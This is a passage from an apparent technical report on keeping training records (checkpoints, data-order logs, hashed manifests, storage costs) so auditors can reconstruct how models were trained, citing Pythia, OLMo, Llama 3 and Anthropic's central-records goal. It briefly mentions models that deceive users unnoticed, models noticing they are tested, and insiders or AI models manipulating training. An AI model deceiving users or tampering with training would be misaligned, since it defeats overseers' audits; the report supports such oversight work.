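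The review also describes labelling errors. Until late February 2026, two small models had names indicating that they were trained on the standard Pile, but they had been trained on the deduplicated copy. As a result, a published comparison of random seeds was partly a comparison of two datasets. For three models in an early version of the suite, a file labelled "step 1000" came from step 500. To catch such mistakes, a reader would need a record linking each checkpoint's hash to a dataset and a step.

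### OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has published its OLMo models in a similar way since 2024. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, the full pretraining data, all metrics from the run and more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. It also lists tools for reproducing the data order and for looking up which data the model saw at each step. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which traced the inner workings of models through all 154 Pythia checkpoints, left OLMo out because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

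For the next generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces the release of all training and evaluation code, datasets, checkpoints and logs. Ai2's code page, *OLMo*, links a configuration file and a log for each run of the smaller models. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model three times on the same 50 billion tokens of high-quality text, each time in a different order, and averaged the three sets of weights. The page gives the seed for each order, but for the averaged model it has only the remark "no config, we just averaged the weights in Python". Because the released weights are not the end point of any single run, an auditor who replayed all three would still need a record of how Ai2 combined them, although a plain average is easy to repeat.

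*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) goes further and covers the whole path from raw text to the finished assistant. The base models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second stage used 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, and a third taught the models to handle long documents. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Ai2 published all the intermediate checkpoints of the base models, the exact tokens they trained on, and the larger pools those tokens came from. For the later stages it published the datasets, code, logs and resulting models. Ai2 later continued the best reinforcement learning run of the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

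| Record | Pythia | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | All intermediate checkpoints of the base models, and the final model of each stage |
| Optimizer state | Public for many checkpoints, with uneven coverage | No entry in the report's list of released items |
| Training data | Tokenized files | The exact tokens for each base stage, the wider source pools and the datasets for later stages |
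| Data order | A script that rebuilds every batch | Seeds and public data-loading code |
| Training code | Public | Public, with separate programs for pretraining and for the later stages |
| Logs | Benchmark scores for some checkpoints | Training logs |
| Stages after pretraining | None | Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning |

Outsiders have used these records to produce checkpoints they needed. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the group cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of the 32-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning, with Ai2's data in the original order, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. The group wanted to trace when the model begins to remark that it is being tested. With the recipe and the data, they could choose how often to save the model instead of relying on the checkpoints Ai2 kept.

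Several things are still missing for an exact replay of Olmo 3, most clearly optimizer state. In slides, Heineman (2026), an Ai2 researcher, defines "fully open" as weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code, and documentation, but does not name optimizer state or data order. For the first OLMo models, Ai2 gave a command that resumes a run from the public checkpoint at step 1,000, which suggests that the files in Ai2's own format contained more than weights. An auditor would have to check whether the same holds for each Olmo 3 checkpoint.

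The runs also changed during training. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining the larger model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. For the smaller model, they stretched the second half of the learning rate schedule to cover the whole dataset. Their table of training speeds gives values from the end of each stage because they improved the software during some runs. The final configuration file alone would therefore not be enough to replay the runs.

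Ai2's reinforcement learning release has the gap described earlier for verification schemes. The datasets for this stage consist of prompts, and Ai2's list of released items does not include the model's attempts or their scores. Old code can also become hard to use. Ai2 has retired the program that trained the two mid-sized OLMo 2 models, and the old configuration files do not work with its successor, according to a copy of the successor's instructions at Ecosyste.ms.

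### LLM360 and Apertus

*LLM360* (2023), from another open project, proposes releasing the data, checkpoint and metrics for each of more than 360 points in a training run. *LLM360 K2* (2025) applies this approach to a model with 65 billion parameters. The team published the exact sequence of training data in chunks, one for each checkpoint, so a reader can find the data used before a given checkpoint by opening the matching chunk. The release also includes system logs, which are not in either of the two lists of OLMo artifacts and are likely to record crashes and restarts.

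*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a Swiss model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues class both versions as fully open, like their own models, because the release includes data from the intermediate stages of development. The larger version is roughly twice the size of the larger Olmo 3 model.

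### How a data-order log works

A data-order log lists the training sequences in the order the model processed them. It can be very compact because it refers to each sequence by number, while the text stays in the data files.

Suppose a dataset has three files that contain 5, 3 and 4 sequences, numbered from 0 to 11 across all three. The first two files contain sequences 0 to 7, so sequence 9 is the second one in the third file. If each sequence has 8,192 tokens, sequence 9 starts 8,192 tokens into that file. Suppose also that the log begins 9, 2, 11, 4 and the model trains on two sequences per step. It trains on sequences 9 and 2 in the first step, and 11 and 4 in the second. An auditor who finds a suspicious passage in sequence 4 can tell from its position in the log that the model trained on it in the second step, and compare the checkpoints saved before and after that step.

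A developer can store this list as a file, as Ai2 did for the first OLMo models, or keep only a seed and the program that shuffles the numbers. MaxText, an open-source training library that can read Olmo's data files, uses the second method. The next sequence depends only on the seed, the step and which machine is loading the data, so the program can resume a run without saving the state of its data loader.

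The seed takes up almost no space, but it is useless if the shuffling program is lost or its behaviour changes in a later version. The stored list works without that program and is larger, though still modest in size. *pile preshuffled seeds*, which holds the order of the Pile under ten different seeds, uses three files per seed, totalling about 2.8 gigabytes for 147 million sequences.

The same calculation can be done for a frontier-sized run. Training on 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192 uses about 1.83 billion sequences. A log with an eight-byte number for each sequence takes up about 15 gigabytes, and a 32-byte hash of each sequence adds about 59 gigabytes, for a total of about 73 gigabytes. By comparison, one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a complete checkpoint is larger. The tokens take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes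 each, but if the developer deletes them, the sequence numbers in the log no longer refer to anything.

### Building a hashed manifest

A developer can build a manifest of the data files in four steps.

1. It hashes every document after cleaning and records where the document came from.
2. It hashes each finished data file and lists the file's path, its number of tokens and the number of its first sequence.
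3. It adds the sequence length, the version of the program that turns text into tokens, and the shuffling seed.
4. It hashes the whole list and gives that one hash to someone outside the company before training starts.

Some of this work already happens for other reasons. Ettinger and colleagues computed a 16-byte hash of each web document to find duplicates. Their filters and deduplication reduced 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and 16-byte hashes of the remaining documents would take about 155 gigabytes. A document-level manifest would therefore be larger than the sequence-level one in the worked example, but it would let an auditor trace a passage back to its source. The developer should also choose a cryptographic hash, because a function that can find accidental duplicates may be easy to fool on purpose.

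MaxText has a simpler version. It computes a fingerprint from the sequence length, number format, tokenizer name and list of files, and its documentation warns that if any of these change, a resumed run "would silently produce different batches". MaxText's index lists each file's path, label, token and sequence counts and starting position, but no hash of its contents, so the fingerprint would stay the same if somebody replaced part of a file with other text of the same length. The fingerprint protects engineers from mistakes, but an auditor would also need hashes of the contents.

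### What breaks the link between a checkpoint and its data

Even an accurate log becomes misleading if the data files change. When a program cuts a long file into consecutive sequences, removing one 700-token document near the start shifts every later boundary, so sequence 9 then contains different text. Keeping the raw data and the filtering code may not be enough to recreate the same files. When Ettinger and colleagues found several identical documents, they kept one arbitrarily, so someone repeating the process might keep another copy, with the same text but a different web address and position in the files. The final tokenized files are therefore worth keeping even when a developer has every program that produced them.

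Packing is another problem. Documents vary in length, so many programs pack several into each sequence to avoid wasted space. According to its guide, OLMo-core, Ai2's current training software, can do this, and it can either split long documents across sequences or discard the excess. If it discards the excess, a manifest of documents would list text that the model was never trained on. The developer needs to keep a map from documents to positions in sequences, or at least the packing settings and the code. Ai2's final mix can also include the same document more than once, so a log meant to show how often the model was trained on a passage has to count sequences in the mix, not documents in the pool.

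Restarts can break the link between checkpoints and data order in two ways. First, if a run saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, crashes at step 1,700 and resumes from the checkpoint, steps 1,001 to 1,700 happen twice, but only the second pass leads to the final model. A log has to mark the abandoned steps, or an auditor will count their data twice. Second, the number of machines may change. MosaicML's data-loading software needs the seed and the batch size for each device to resume in the same order. A run that moves from 512 processors to 1,024, as Olmo 3's did, may have to change that batch size.

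Some programs choose the data mixture during training. Ecosyste.ms' *ODM* describes one such method, online data mixing, built on the same training library that EleutherAI used for Pythia. If the program chooses each batch based on the model's performance on each source, a seed cannot reproduce the order without also reproducing the model, so the data loader has to log what it supplied at each step. At eight bytes per sequence, this log takes no more space than a list made in advance. It also records what happened after a restart, so it is safer even for runs with a fixed order.

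### The objection from size and secrecy

Open runs are much smaller than the largest commercial ones. DeepSeek-V3 has about 21 times as many parameters as Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, and closed models may be larger still. The Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

This matters more for some records than for others. The data-order log and the manifest grow with the number of tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, less than three times the 5.5 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3's larger model. The worked example already assumes 15 trillion tokens, so these records should be affordable at that scale. Checkpoints grow with the number of parameters. Ai2 saved one at least every 1,000 steps for OLMo 2, but that does not show that a company with a trillion-parameter model can do the same. The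 open runs offer the least evidence about reinforcement learning. Ai2's final runs for the first version of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model in the family, took about five days, and Ai2 did not list the attempts among the records it released.

Secrecy is a good reason for a company not to publish its data mixture, but a weaker reason not to record it. Ai2's files would be just as useful to an auditor if they sat on a private server, with only the hash of the manifest held outside. A private record would still describe the company's most valuable data in detail, and a thief or an opponent in a lawsuit might want it. The company could store the record separately from the data and leave out much of its research. Ai2's *omai compute now live* estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Tracing how a released model changed mostly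 requires the records of the runs that led to it, which are a small part of what a company would want to protect.

The open projects also had an incentive that companies lack, because they wanted other people to study their models. Pythia's developers put consistency ahead of performance for this reason, yet their archive contained mislabelled models for years. A company that keeps records only in case an auditor asks has less reason to notice such errors. Asking an engineer from another team to find the batches before a chosen checkpoint and replay one step would show whether the archive works. If the company runs this test early, the people who made the archive will still be there to repair it.

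## The storage cost of full checkpoints, from Llama 3 405B to trillion-parameter models

Ai2's checkpoints came from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are many times that size. Meta has given the best public account of storage on a larger run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's storage system for the run held 240 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes each) on 7,500 servers. It could sustain a throughput of 2 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes) per second, with a peak of 7. Saving a checkpoint still used all of that throughput for short periods, because thousands of processors write their shares of the model at once.

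Meta saved checkpoints of Llama 3 405B "for recovery and debugging". In one 54-day stretch the training run stopped 466 times, more than eight times a day, mostly because of hardware faults, and each time it had to resume from a checkpoint. Engineers therefore want to save very often, but they have little use for a checkpoint once the next one exists. An auditor needs far fewer checkpoints but needs them for years. The cost of an archive therefore depends mostly on how many of the recovery checkpoints the developer keeps.

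### Bytes per parameter

The size of a checkpoint is a simple product:

checkpoint size = number of parameters × bytes kept per parameter

A weight in 32-bit precision takes 4 bytes. AdamW, the optimizer Meta used, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, which take another 8 bytes at 32 bits. A full checkpoint therefore takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.9 TB for Llama 3 405B and 12 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Random-number state, the position in the data and the configuration add almost nothing. Divided among 16,384 processors, 4.9 TB is about 300 MB each, within the range of 1 MB to 4 GB per processor given in Meta's paper.

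Real checkpoints can be somewhat larger than 12 bytes per parameter. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. The extra two bytes would match a 16-bit copy of the weights saved alongside the 32-bit one.

Optimizer state makes up most of a large model's checkpoint, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). It accounts for two thirds of a checkpoint that stores 12 bytes per parameter. Some newer optimizers need less. Muon, which several developers of very large models now use, keeps one running value per weight, according to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another recent model. With 32-bit values, that cuts the checkpoint from 12 to 8 bytes per parameter.

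At least three open models have a trillion parameters or more. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, with Muon for most weights and AdamW for the rest. Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for K3, which also used a form of Muon.

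| Model | Parameters | Weights only, 16-bit | Full state with Muon (8 bytes) | Full state with AdamW (12 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 0.8 TB | 3.2 TB | 4.9 TB (used AdamW) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 8 TB | 12 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 12.8 TB | 19.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 22.4 TB | 33.6 TB |

Lower precision shrinks the weights further. K3's developers trained it to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and at half a byte per weight the released model takes up about 1.4 TB. This kind of training normally keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight, because most updates are too small to register in 4 bits. An auditor could test the 4-bit file but couldn't use it to resume training exactly.

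The three open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. K2 activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters, and Kimi's model card for K3 gives 104 billion activated out of 2.8 trillion. The computation needed for training scales with the activated parameters, but a checkpoint has to hold all of them. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per activated parameter per token, K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirteenth of Llama 3's total. Its full checkpoint, at 8 TB, is still more than one and a half times the size of Llama 3's. Storage is therefore a larger share of the cost for models of this kind.

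### The price of a thousand checkpoints

A developer that keeps 1,000 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 12 TB each, needs 12 PB of storage, about a twentieth of what Meta had for Llama 3. Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian gives the list price of Amazon's S3, a widely used cloud storage service, as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 above that. At these rates, storing the checkpoints would cost about $253,000 a month, or $30 million over ten years.

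Standard storage returns a file within milliseconds, which an auditor seldom needs. Amazon's cheapest archive tier costs $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, according to the consultant Ravi Kanani (2026) in *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026*. At that price, the same 12 PB costs about $12,000 a month, or $1.4 million over ten years. Rojas (2026) explains in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* that cloud companies can charge so little because they bet that customers will never open most of these files, which lets them spin the hardware down and handle requests in batches.

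Retrieval costs extra. According to Kanani, restoring 10 TB costs $200 and takes 12 hours, so retrieving one 12 TB checkpoint costs $240. Restoring all 1,000 costs $240,000, about as much as storing them for 20 months. If an auditor wants to test every checkpoint, it helps to have stored the weights and optimizer state in separate files, because the weights can then be restored alone. A 16-bit copy of the weights from all 1,000 checkpoints takes up 2 PB and costs about $40,000 to restore.

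AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also charges for requests, replication and data transfer. *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026), a general guide, lists a price of $0.09 per gigabyte for moving data out of AWS. At that rate, moving one checkpoint would cost $1,080 and moving the full set more than $1 million, before any volume discount. An auditor who works inside the developer's cloud account avoids this charge. Amazon also bills for at least 180 days of storage for every file in its cheapest tier, so that tier is a poor choice for checkpoints that a developer expects to delete after a week.

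A second archive copy, in another region or with another company, brings the ten-year storage bill to about $2.9 million. Encryption hardly changes the size of the files, but the developer has to keep the keys safe for ten years, since losing them would make the archive unreadable. The developer also has to compress the files before encrypting them, because encrypted data does not compress.

These prices may not last ten years. In *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, Shanklin (2026) reported in September that both solid-state and hard drives had doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. In *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, Kovar (2026) reported that the storage company NetApp raised prices on its hard-drive systems by up to 40% on October 31. Amazon had not raised its list prices by late September. If its archive price doubled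 immediately and stayed there, one copy of the 12 PB would cost $2.9 million over ten years, which is still small compared with the cost of training such a model.

### Storage against replay

A developer can keep fewer checkpoints if it is willing to pay more to re-run parts of training later. Suppose a run cost $100 million in computing. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running the segment between two of them means repeating 0.1% of the run, which costs $100,000. With 100 checkpoints, each segment is 1% of the run and costs $1 million to repeat. If the run took 90 days, re-running a segment on the original cluster would take about two hours in the first case and about 22 hours in the second.

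| Trillion-parameter model, ten years | 100 checkpoints | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2 PB | 12 PB |
| Archive storage | $0.14 million | $1.4 million |
| Standard storage at $0.023 | $3.3 million | $33 million |
| Replaying one segment | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Archive storage and ten replays | $10.1 million | $2.4 million |
| Standard storage and ten replays | $13.3 million | $34.1 million |

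At archive prices, storing the extra 900 checkpoints costs about $1.3 million and saves $900,000 each time someone replays a segment, so it pays for itself by the second replay. At standard prices, that takes 33 replays.

The best number to keep follows from a short formula. Let *s* be the price of keeping one checkpoint for the whole period, *R* the cost of the run and *r* the number of segments that auditors will replay. Keeping *n* evenly spaced checkpoints costs

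total = s × n + r × R ÷ n

Storage cost rises with the number of checkpoints kept, *n*, while replay cost falls. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at n = √(r × R ÷ s), where *r* is the number of replays, *R* is the cost of the run and *s* is the cost of storing one checkpoint. Archiving one checkpoint for ten years costs about $1,430, so the cheapest number to keep for ten replays of a $100 million run is about 840. At the standard price of $33,000 per checkpoint, it is about 170. The developer has to guess *r* in advance, but a wrong guess has a limited effect because four times as many replays only doubles the cheapest number.

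Research prototypes face the same trade-off on a much smaller scale. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the storage needed is the number of training steps divided by the saving interval *k*, times the size of one checkpoint, plus the dataset if verification will happen later. Doubling *k* halves the checkpoint storage but can make verification less accurate. *OVIG* (2026) also treats the interval as a setting that trades detail for storage.

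The $100,000 figure for a replay is probably too low. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced fine-tuning, counts each replay twice in its cost model because the provider and the auditor both repeat the work. Setting a fair tolerance can cost much more. In tests on tiny models, Nguyen and colleagues found that verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as a full retraining, because the verifier first trained its own reference model to learn how far honest runs differ. A developer is unlikely to do that for a $100 million model, but it could replay a few segments itself during the run and record how far each replay differed from the original.

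Making every replay exact can cost even more. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, whose software forces graphics processors, ordinary processors and Apple computers to give identical results. Anyone can replay any step on one machine and compare the result with a published hash. But ordinary training software ran about five times as fast on the same six servers. If that ratio held for a $100 million run, exact replay across all kinds of hardware would add $400 million, hundreds of times the cost of the archive. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cheaper method, low-level routines that give repeatable results during training with what the company calls minimal loss of performance. DeepSeek wrote them to help engineers trace faults and sudden rises in the error. They aren't guaranteed to give the same result on another maker's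 chips, so a developer that relies on such routines would want to keep some of the original hardware for audits.

### Which checkpoints to keep

Saving checkpoints at even intervals is the simplest schedule, and it suits an auditor who doesn't know where to look. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the state at every step. To check step 1,750, an auditor starts from the checkpoint at step 1,700 and replays 50 steps, and can compare the state with the recorded hash after each one. Computing the hashes took about six seconds per step and cut training speed by 22%, because the software first had to copy the state out of the GPUs. The team expects to remove nearly all of that delay by hashing on the GPUs.

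Other schedules save more often at the start, when a model changes fastest. Pythia, for example, made ten early saves, each at twice the step of the one before. Continuing that pattern through a run of a million steps would take only 20 checkpoints, with the last at step 524,288. If the whole run cost $100 million, replaying the steps after that checkpoint would cost about $48 million. Pythia's developers avoided this by switching to even spacing. Dense early saves are useful to researchers who study how models learn their first skills, but a safety auditor will more often care about the last part of pretraining and the stages after it.

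A third approach is to save checkpoints around changes to the training run. Llama 3's developers made many such changes during pretraining. They doubled the batch size twice, raised the length of text the model could handle in six stages, added more recent web pages late in the run and reduced the share of data that turned out to be low quality. If the developer of a trillion-parameter model kept full checkpoints from just before and just after 50 such changes, archiving all 100 for ten years would cost about $140,000. An auditor could then compare the model on either side of each change without rerunning any training.

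A trigger for a sudden event, such as a rise in the error, fires only after the event, so a checkpoint from before it must still exist. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), on the cluster that DeepSeek built, gives a typical saving interval of five minutes. If the software kept only the latest ten checkpoints, engineers would have less than an hour to notice a problem and move an earlier one to the archive. An event-based schedule also misses changes that its monitors don't measure, such as a model slowly beginning to deceive its users while the error falls as expected. The safest plan is to keep evenly spaced checkpoints, with extra ones around known changes.

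Schedules can also differ between parts of a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes an audit method for fine-tuning by an outside provider, saves most layers at long intervals, but at the end of every block of steps it can save the layers whose arithmetic does not repeat exactly. *LayerCheck* (2026) adapts its saving to how far each layer has drifted. In tests on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, saving at every step with this method increased training time by 11.7% to 20.0%. One competing system took 3.76 times as long on the largest model in that comparison.

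Layer-by-layer saving complicates audits because, if the layers in an archive come from different steps, together they do not form a state that the model was ever in. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a tool that merges partial checkpoints into a complete "Frankenstein" checkpoint from which training can continue. That may be enough for an engineer restarting a run, but an auditor who replays from the merged file will not arrive at the recorded next state, and cannot easily tell whether the merging or something else caused the difference.

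### Compression and faster saving

Compression usually relies on the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints. *BitSnap* (2025) saves one complete base checkpoint and then only the changes to the weights. For the optimizer state, it sorts the values into clusters and replaces each with the closest of a small set of 8-bit values. On GPT models, this made the weights 16 times smaller and halved the optimizer state. At 12 bytes per parameter, the weights would shrink from 4 bytes to 0.25 and the optimizer state from 8 to 4, so a 12 TB checkpoint would still take up 4.25 TB.

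Replacing values with close ones is harmless for most engineering purposes, but it makes exact replay impossible. In the toy model with a weight of 0.5 and a memory of −0.2, rounding the archived memory to −0.19 would make the next step lead to 0.5671 instead of 0.568. *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* (Kim and Belyaev, 2025) uses the previous checkpoint to predict the next one and stores the result compactly, and it also rounds values to save more space. It describes recovery as "near-lossless", meaning that training continues well, which is a weaker standard than matching a hash. Storing only changes also makes the files depend on one another, so a damaged base checkpoint can spoil every one that builds on it.

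At archive prices, BitSnap's compression ratios would reduce the ten-year cost of storing 1,000 checkpoints from $1.4 million to about $0.5 million. But its rounding prevents exact replay, and saving $0.9 million seems a poor reason to give that up for a $100 million run. Lossless compression preserves exact replay, and the developer can test it by restoring a file and comparing hashes.

The time spent saving checkpoints is a separate problem, and until recently it was the more expensive one. *LLMTailor* cites estimates that checkpointing can take 12% of training time and sometimes as much as 43%. On a $100 million run, 12% is $12 million, several times the price of the archive. Newer systems copy the state to ordinary memory and write it to disk while training continues. DeepSeek's cluster writes more than 10 gigabytes per second from each server and finishes a save in a few seconds. Wan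 and colleagues report that ByteDance's system cut pauses in training by a factor of up to 161 and finished each save up to ten times faster than the best alternatives.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints of recent changes in the training machines' memory and sends complete ones to remote storage in the background. Each save took less than ten seconds on models of up to 40 billion parameters. The frequent checkpoints are lost when the machines' memory is cleared, so an archive built on this design would contain only the complete ones.

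An archive adds little to these pauses, because it can reuse checkpoints that the run has already written for recovery. Copying out 1,000 of them over 90 days means moving one 12 TB checkpoint about every two hours. That takes about 1.5 gigabytes per second, less than a thousandth of what Meta's storage could sustain.

### Where cost is a real obstacle

For the main pretraining run of a $100 million model, cost is a weak reason to delete everything but the last few checkpoints. Archiving 1,000 full checkpoints for ten years costs about 1.4% of the cost of the run. A cheaper mixture would serve most audits, such as 100 full checkpoints for replay and 900 copies of the weights alone, in 16-bit precision, for testing the model's behaviour over time. This mixture takes up 3 PB and costs about $360,000 to archive for ten years. The retention period could also be shorter, as in Shavit's scheme,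 where it ends with the inspection. Archiving all 1,000 full checkpoints for one year costs about $143,000.

Keeping every checkpoint would be too expensive. A 90-day run that saves every five minutes produces about 26,000 checkpoints. For a trillion-parameter model, they would take up 311 PB, more than the storage system Meta built for Llama 3, and cost $37 million to store for ten years even in the cheapest tier. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints in fast storage is also hard to justify, except during the months when researchers use them often.

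Storage is a larger share of the cost for developers who train large mixture-of-experts models cheaply. If a run the size of Kimi K2 cost $10 million, storing 1,000 full checkpoints of 8 TB each for ten years would add nearly 10%. Keeping only 100 would add about 1%, but each replay would then repeat 1% of the run, which would cost $100,000 in computing.

Exploratory runs are the hardest case because a developer may do hundreds of them for every model it releases. Storing full checkpoints from all of them could cost more than storing the archive of the final run, and few would matter to an auditor. Their configurations, logs and final scores are tiny, and would at least let an auditor see which experiments took place. If a released model started from an exploratory checkpoint, however, that run is part of the model's history, and the developer should keep its checkpoints on the same terms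 as those of the main run.

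## Anthropic's central development records and the tracking tools already in use

Whether a developer keeps an affordable archive depends on its policy and on what its software records by default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a goal for its own records, with a target date.

### The "eyes on everything" goal

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets that dates from February 2026, Anthropic aims to "establish comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" (Anthropic, 2026). The company also wants AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI models. It calls the result an "eyes on everything" state and aims to reach it by January 1, 2027.

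In May, Anthropic repeated the goal with the same wording and date, and both were unchanged in the list of goals dated October 19. Between April and October, the company logged twelve updates to the Roadmap, completing, retiring or rescheduling several other goals. None of the updates concerns the records, so outsiders cannot tell how far that work has progressed.

One reason for the goal is that Anthropic wants to be sure no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives a fuller version of the goal. In it, Anthropic plans to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of critical development work. It would use AI to check the logs for, among other things, training processes or data that conflict with Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how its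 models should behave. This check requires logs that describe the data and training procedure in some detail. But neither statement mentions checkpoints, optimizer state or data order, and neither sets a retention period.

A log that can catch insiders may not hold enough information to reconstruct a training run. If an employee swapped one training file for another on the ninth day, a security log might record the employee's name, the file's path and the time, which is enough to start an investigation. To find out how the swap affected the model, an auditor would also need both versions of the file, the data order and the checkpoints from before and after the swap. Anthropic's wording clearly covers the employee's action, but it is unclear whether it commits the company to keeping the files.

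Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as public targets on which it will grade itself and "not hard commitments". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the whole policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objected that so much flexibility requires an equal amount of trust. Anthropic argues that a public date helps many departments coordinate, and it promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Missing the date for most of the goals only delays the work, but records that are not kept in the meantime may be permanently lost.

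The journalist Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January so that it could raise its safety and security standards first. The central records could cover that run from its first step if they are ready on time, but if they are three months late, the company will have to reconstruct the early part of the run from whatever its engineers kept.

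Outsiders might not see the records even then. Under the policy, Anthropic will publish the status of this work in its Risk Reports and give some of those reports to external reviewers nearly unredacted. The reviewers would read Anthropic's account of its logs and could ask follow-up questions. Anthropic also recently committed to accepting evaluators who work inside the company. They would have deeper access to internal information and might be able to read the logs themselves.

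Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company used an oversight process to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run also flagged nothing. Stopping is reasonable if the company keeps the data, because next year's model might detect conflicts that this year's could not. A separate Roadmap goal on "data retention", which Anthropic closed in May, concerned customers' use of its models, not training records.

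Central logs can also be incomplete because someone turned logging off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant for internal use, that disabled the filters on a platform where contractors talked to Anthropic's models, along with the logging of anything those filters would have flagged. This left no flags to review from the affected period, but Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

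Outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether a log exists. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic for a second time whether anyone had collected network logs from certain test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

### What other developers' frameworks record

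OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published safety frameworks organised around dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and matches them with security and deployment measures. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework sets risk thresholds at which the company would withhold a model or stop developing it.

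These procedures produce records of tests and decisions, which could help an auditor see why a company released a model. But a report on a model's capabilities does not contain the data order or the checkpoints from the second month of training, and none of the procedures is a schedule for keeping training records.

They are also weak evidence of what the companies keep in practice. OpenAI's goblin investigation, for example, shows that the company had kept attempts, reward scores and fine-tuning data long enough to trace a habit across several models. OpenAI has since proposed write-once storage for some records. Anthropic's goal is more useful to an outsider than a good but unannounced practice, because an auditor can ask in January whether the company met it.

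### Experiment trackers

Much of the information for central records is already in tools that engineers use for convenience. These tools include experiment trackers, which receive numbers from a training script while it runs and store them in a database, where the team can plot and compare runs. Two common trackers are Weights & Biases, owned by the cloud company CoreWeave, and the open-source MLflow.

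By default, Weights & Biases records the command that launched the script, the code version, the installed Python packages, the hardware and the script's printed output. The script has to supply anything specific to the training. If an engineer passes the learning rate to the tracker but writes the batch size directly into the code, only the learning rate appears among the run's settings. With automatic logging turned on, MLflow can collect more from the training libraries it supports.

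A Weights & Biases user with the right permissions can change the settings of a finished run or delete it. MLflow users cannot overwrite a parameter with a new value, but they can edit a run's tags and delete runs, and an administrator can later purge the deleted ones. Researchers need these features to correct mislabelled experiments and clear away failed ones. But if the database holds only the latest version, an auditor cannot tell whether a change was a correction or a cover-up.

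Restarts can also corrupt a log that nobody has edited. In Weights & Biases, step numbers are supposed to increase, so when a run repeats steps after a crash, the tracker ignores the second set of numbers unless the engineer has first rewound the stored record. The log then shows the abandoned attempt at those steps, although the final model came from the repeated one. If the run resumed exactly, the two sets of numbers agree and the log is still accurate. If it lost its random-number state, a later replay will not match the log, and the auditor will have to work out that the restart caused the mismatch, not tampering.

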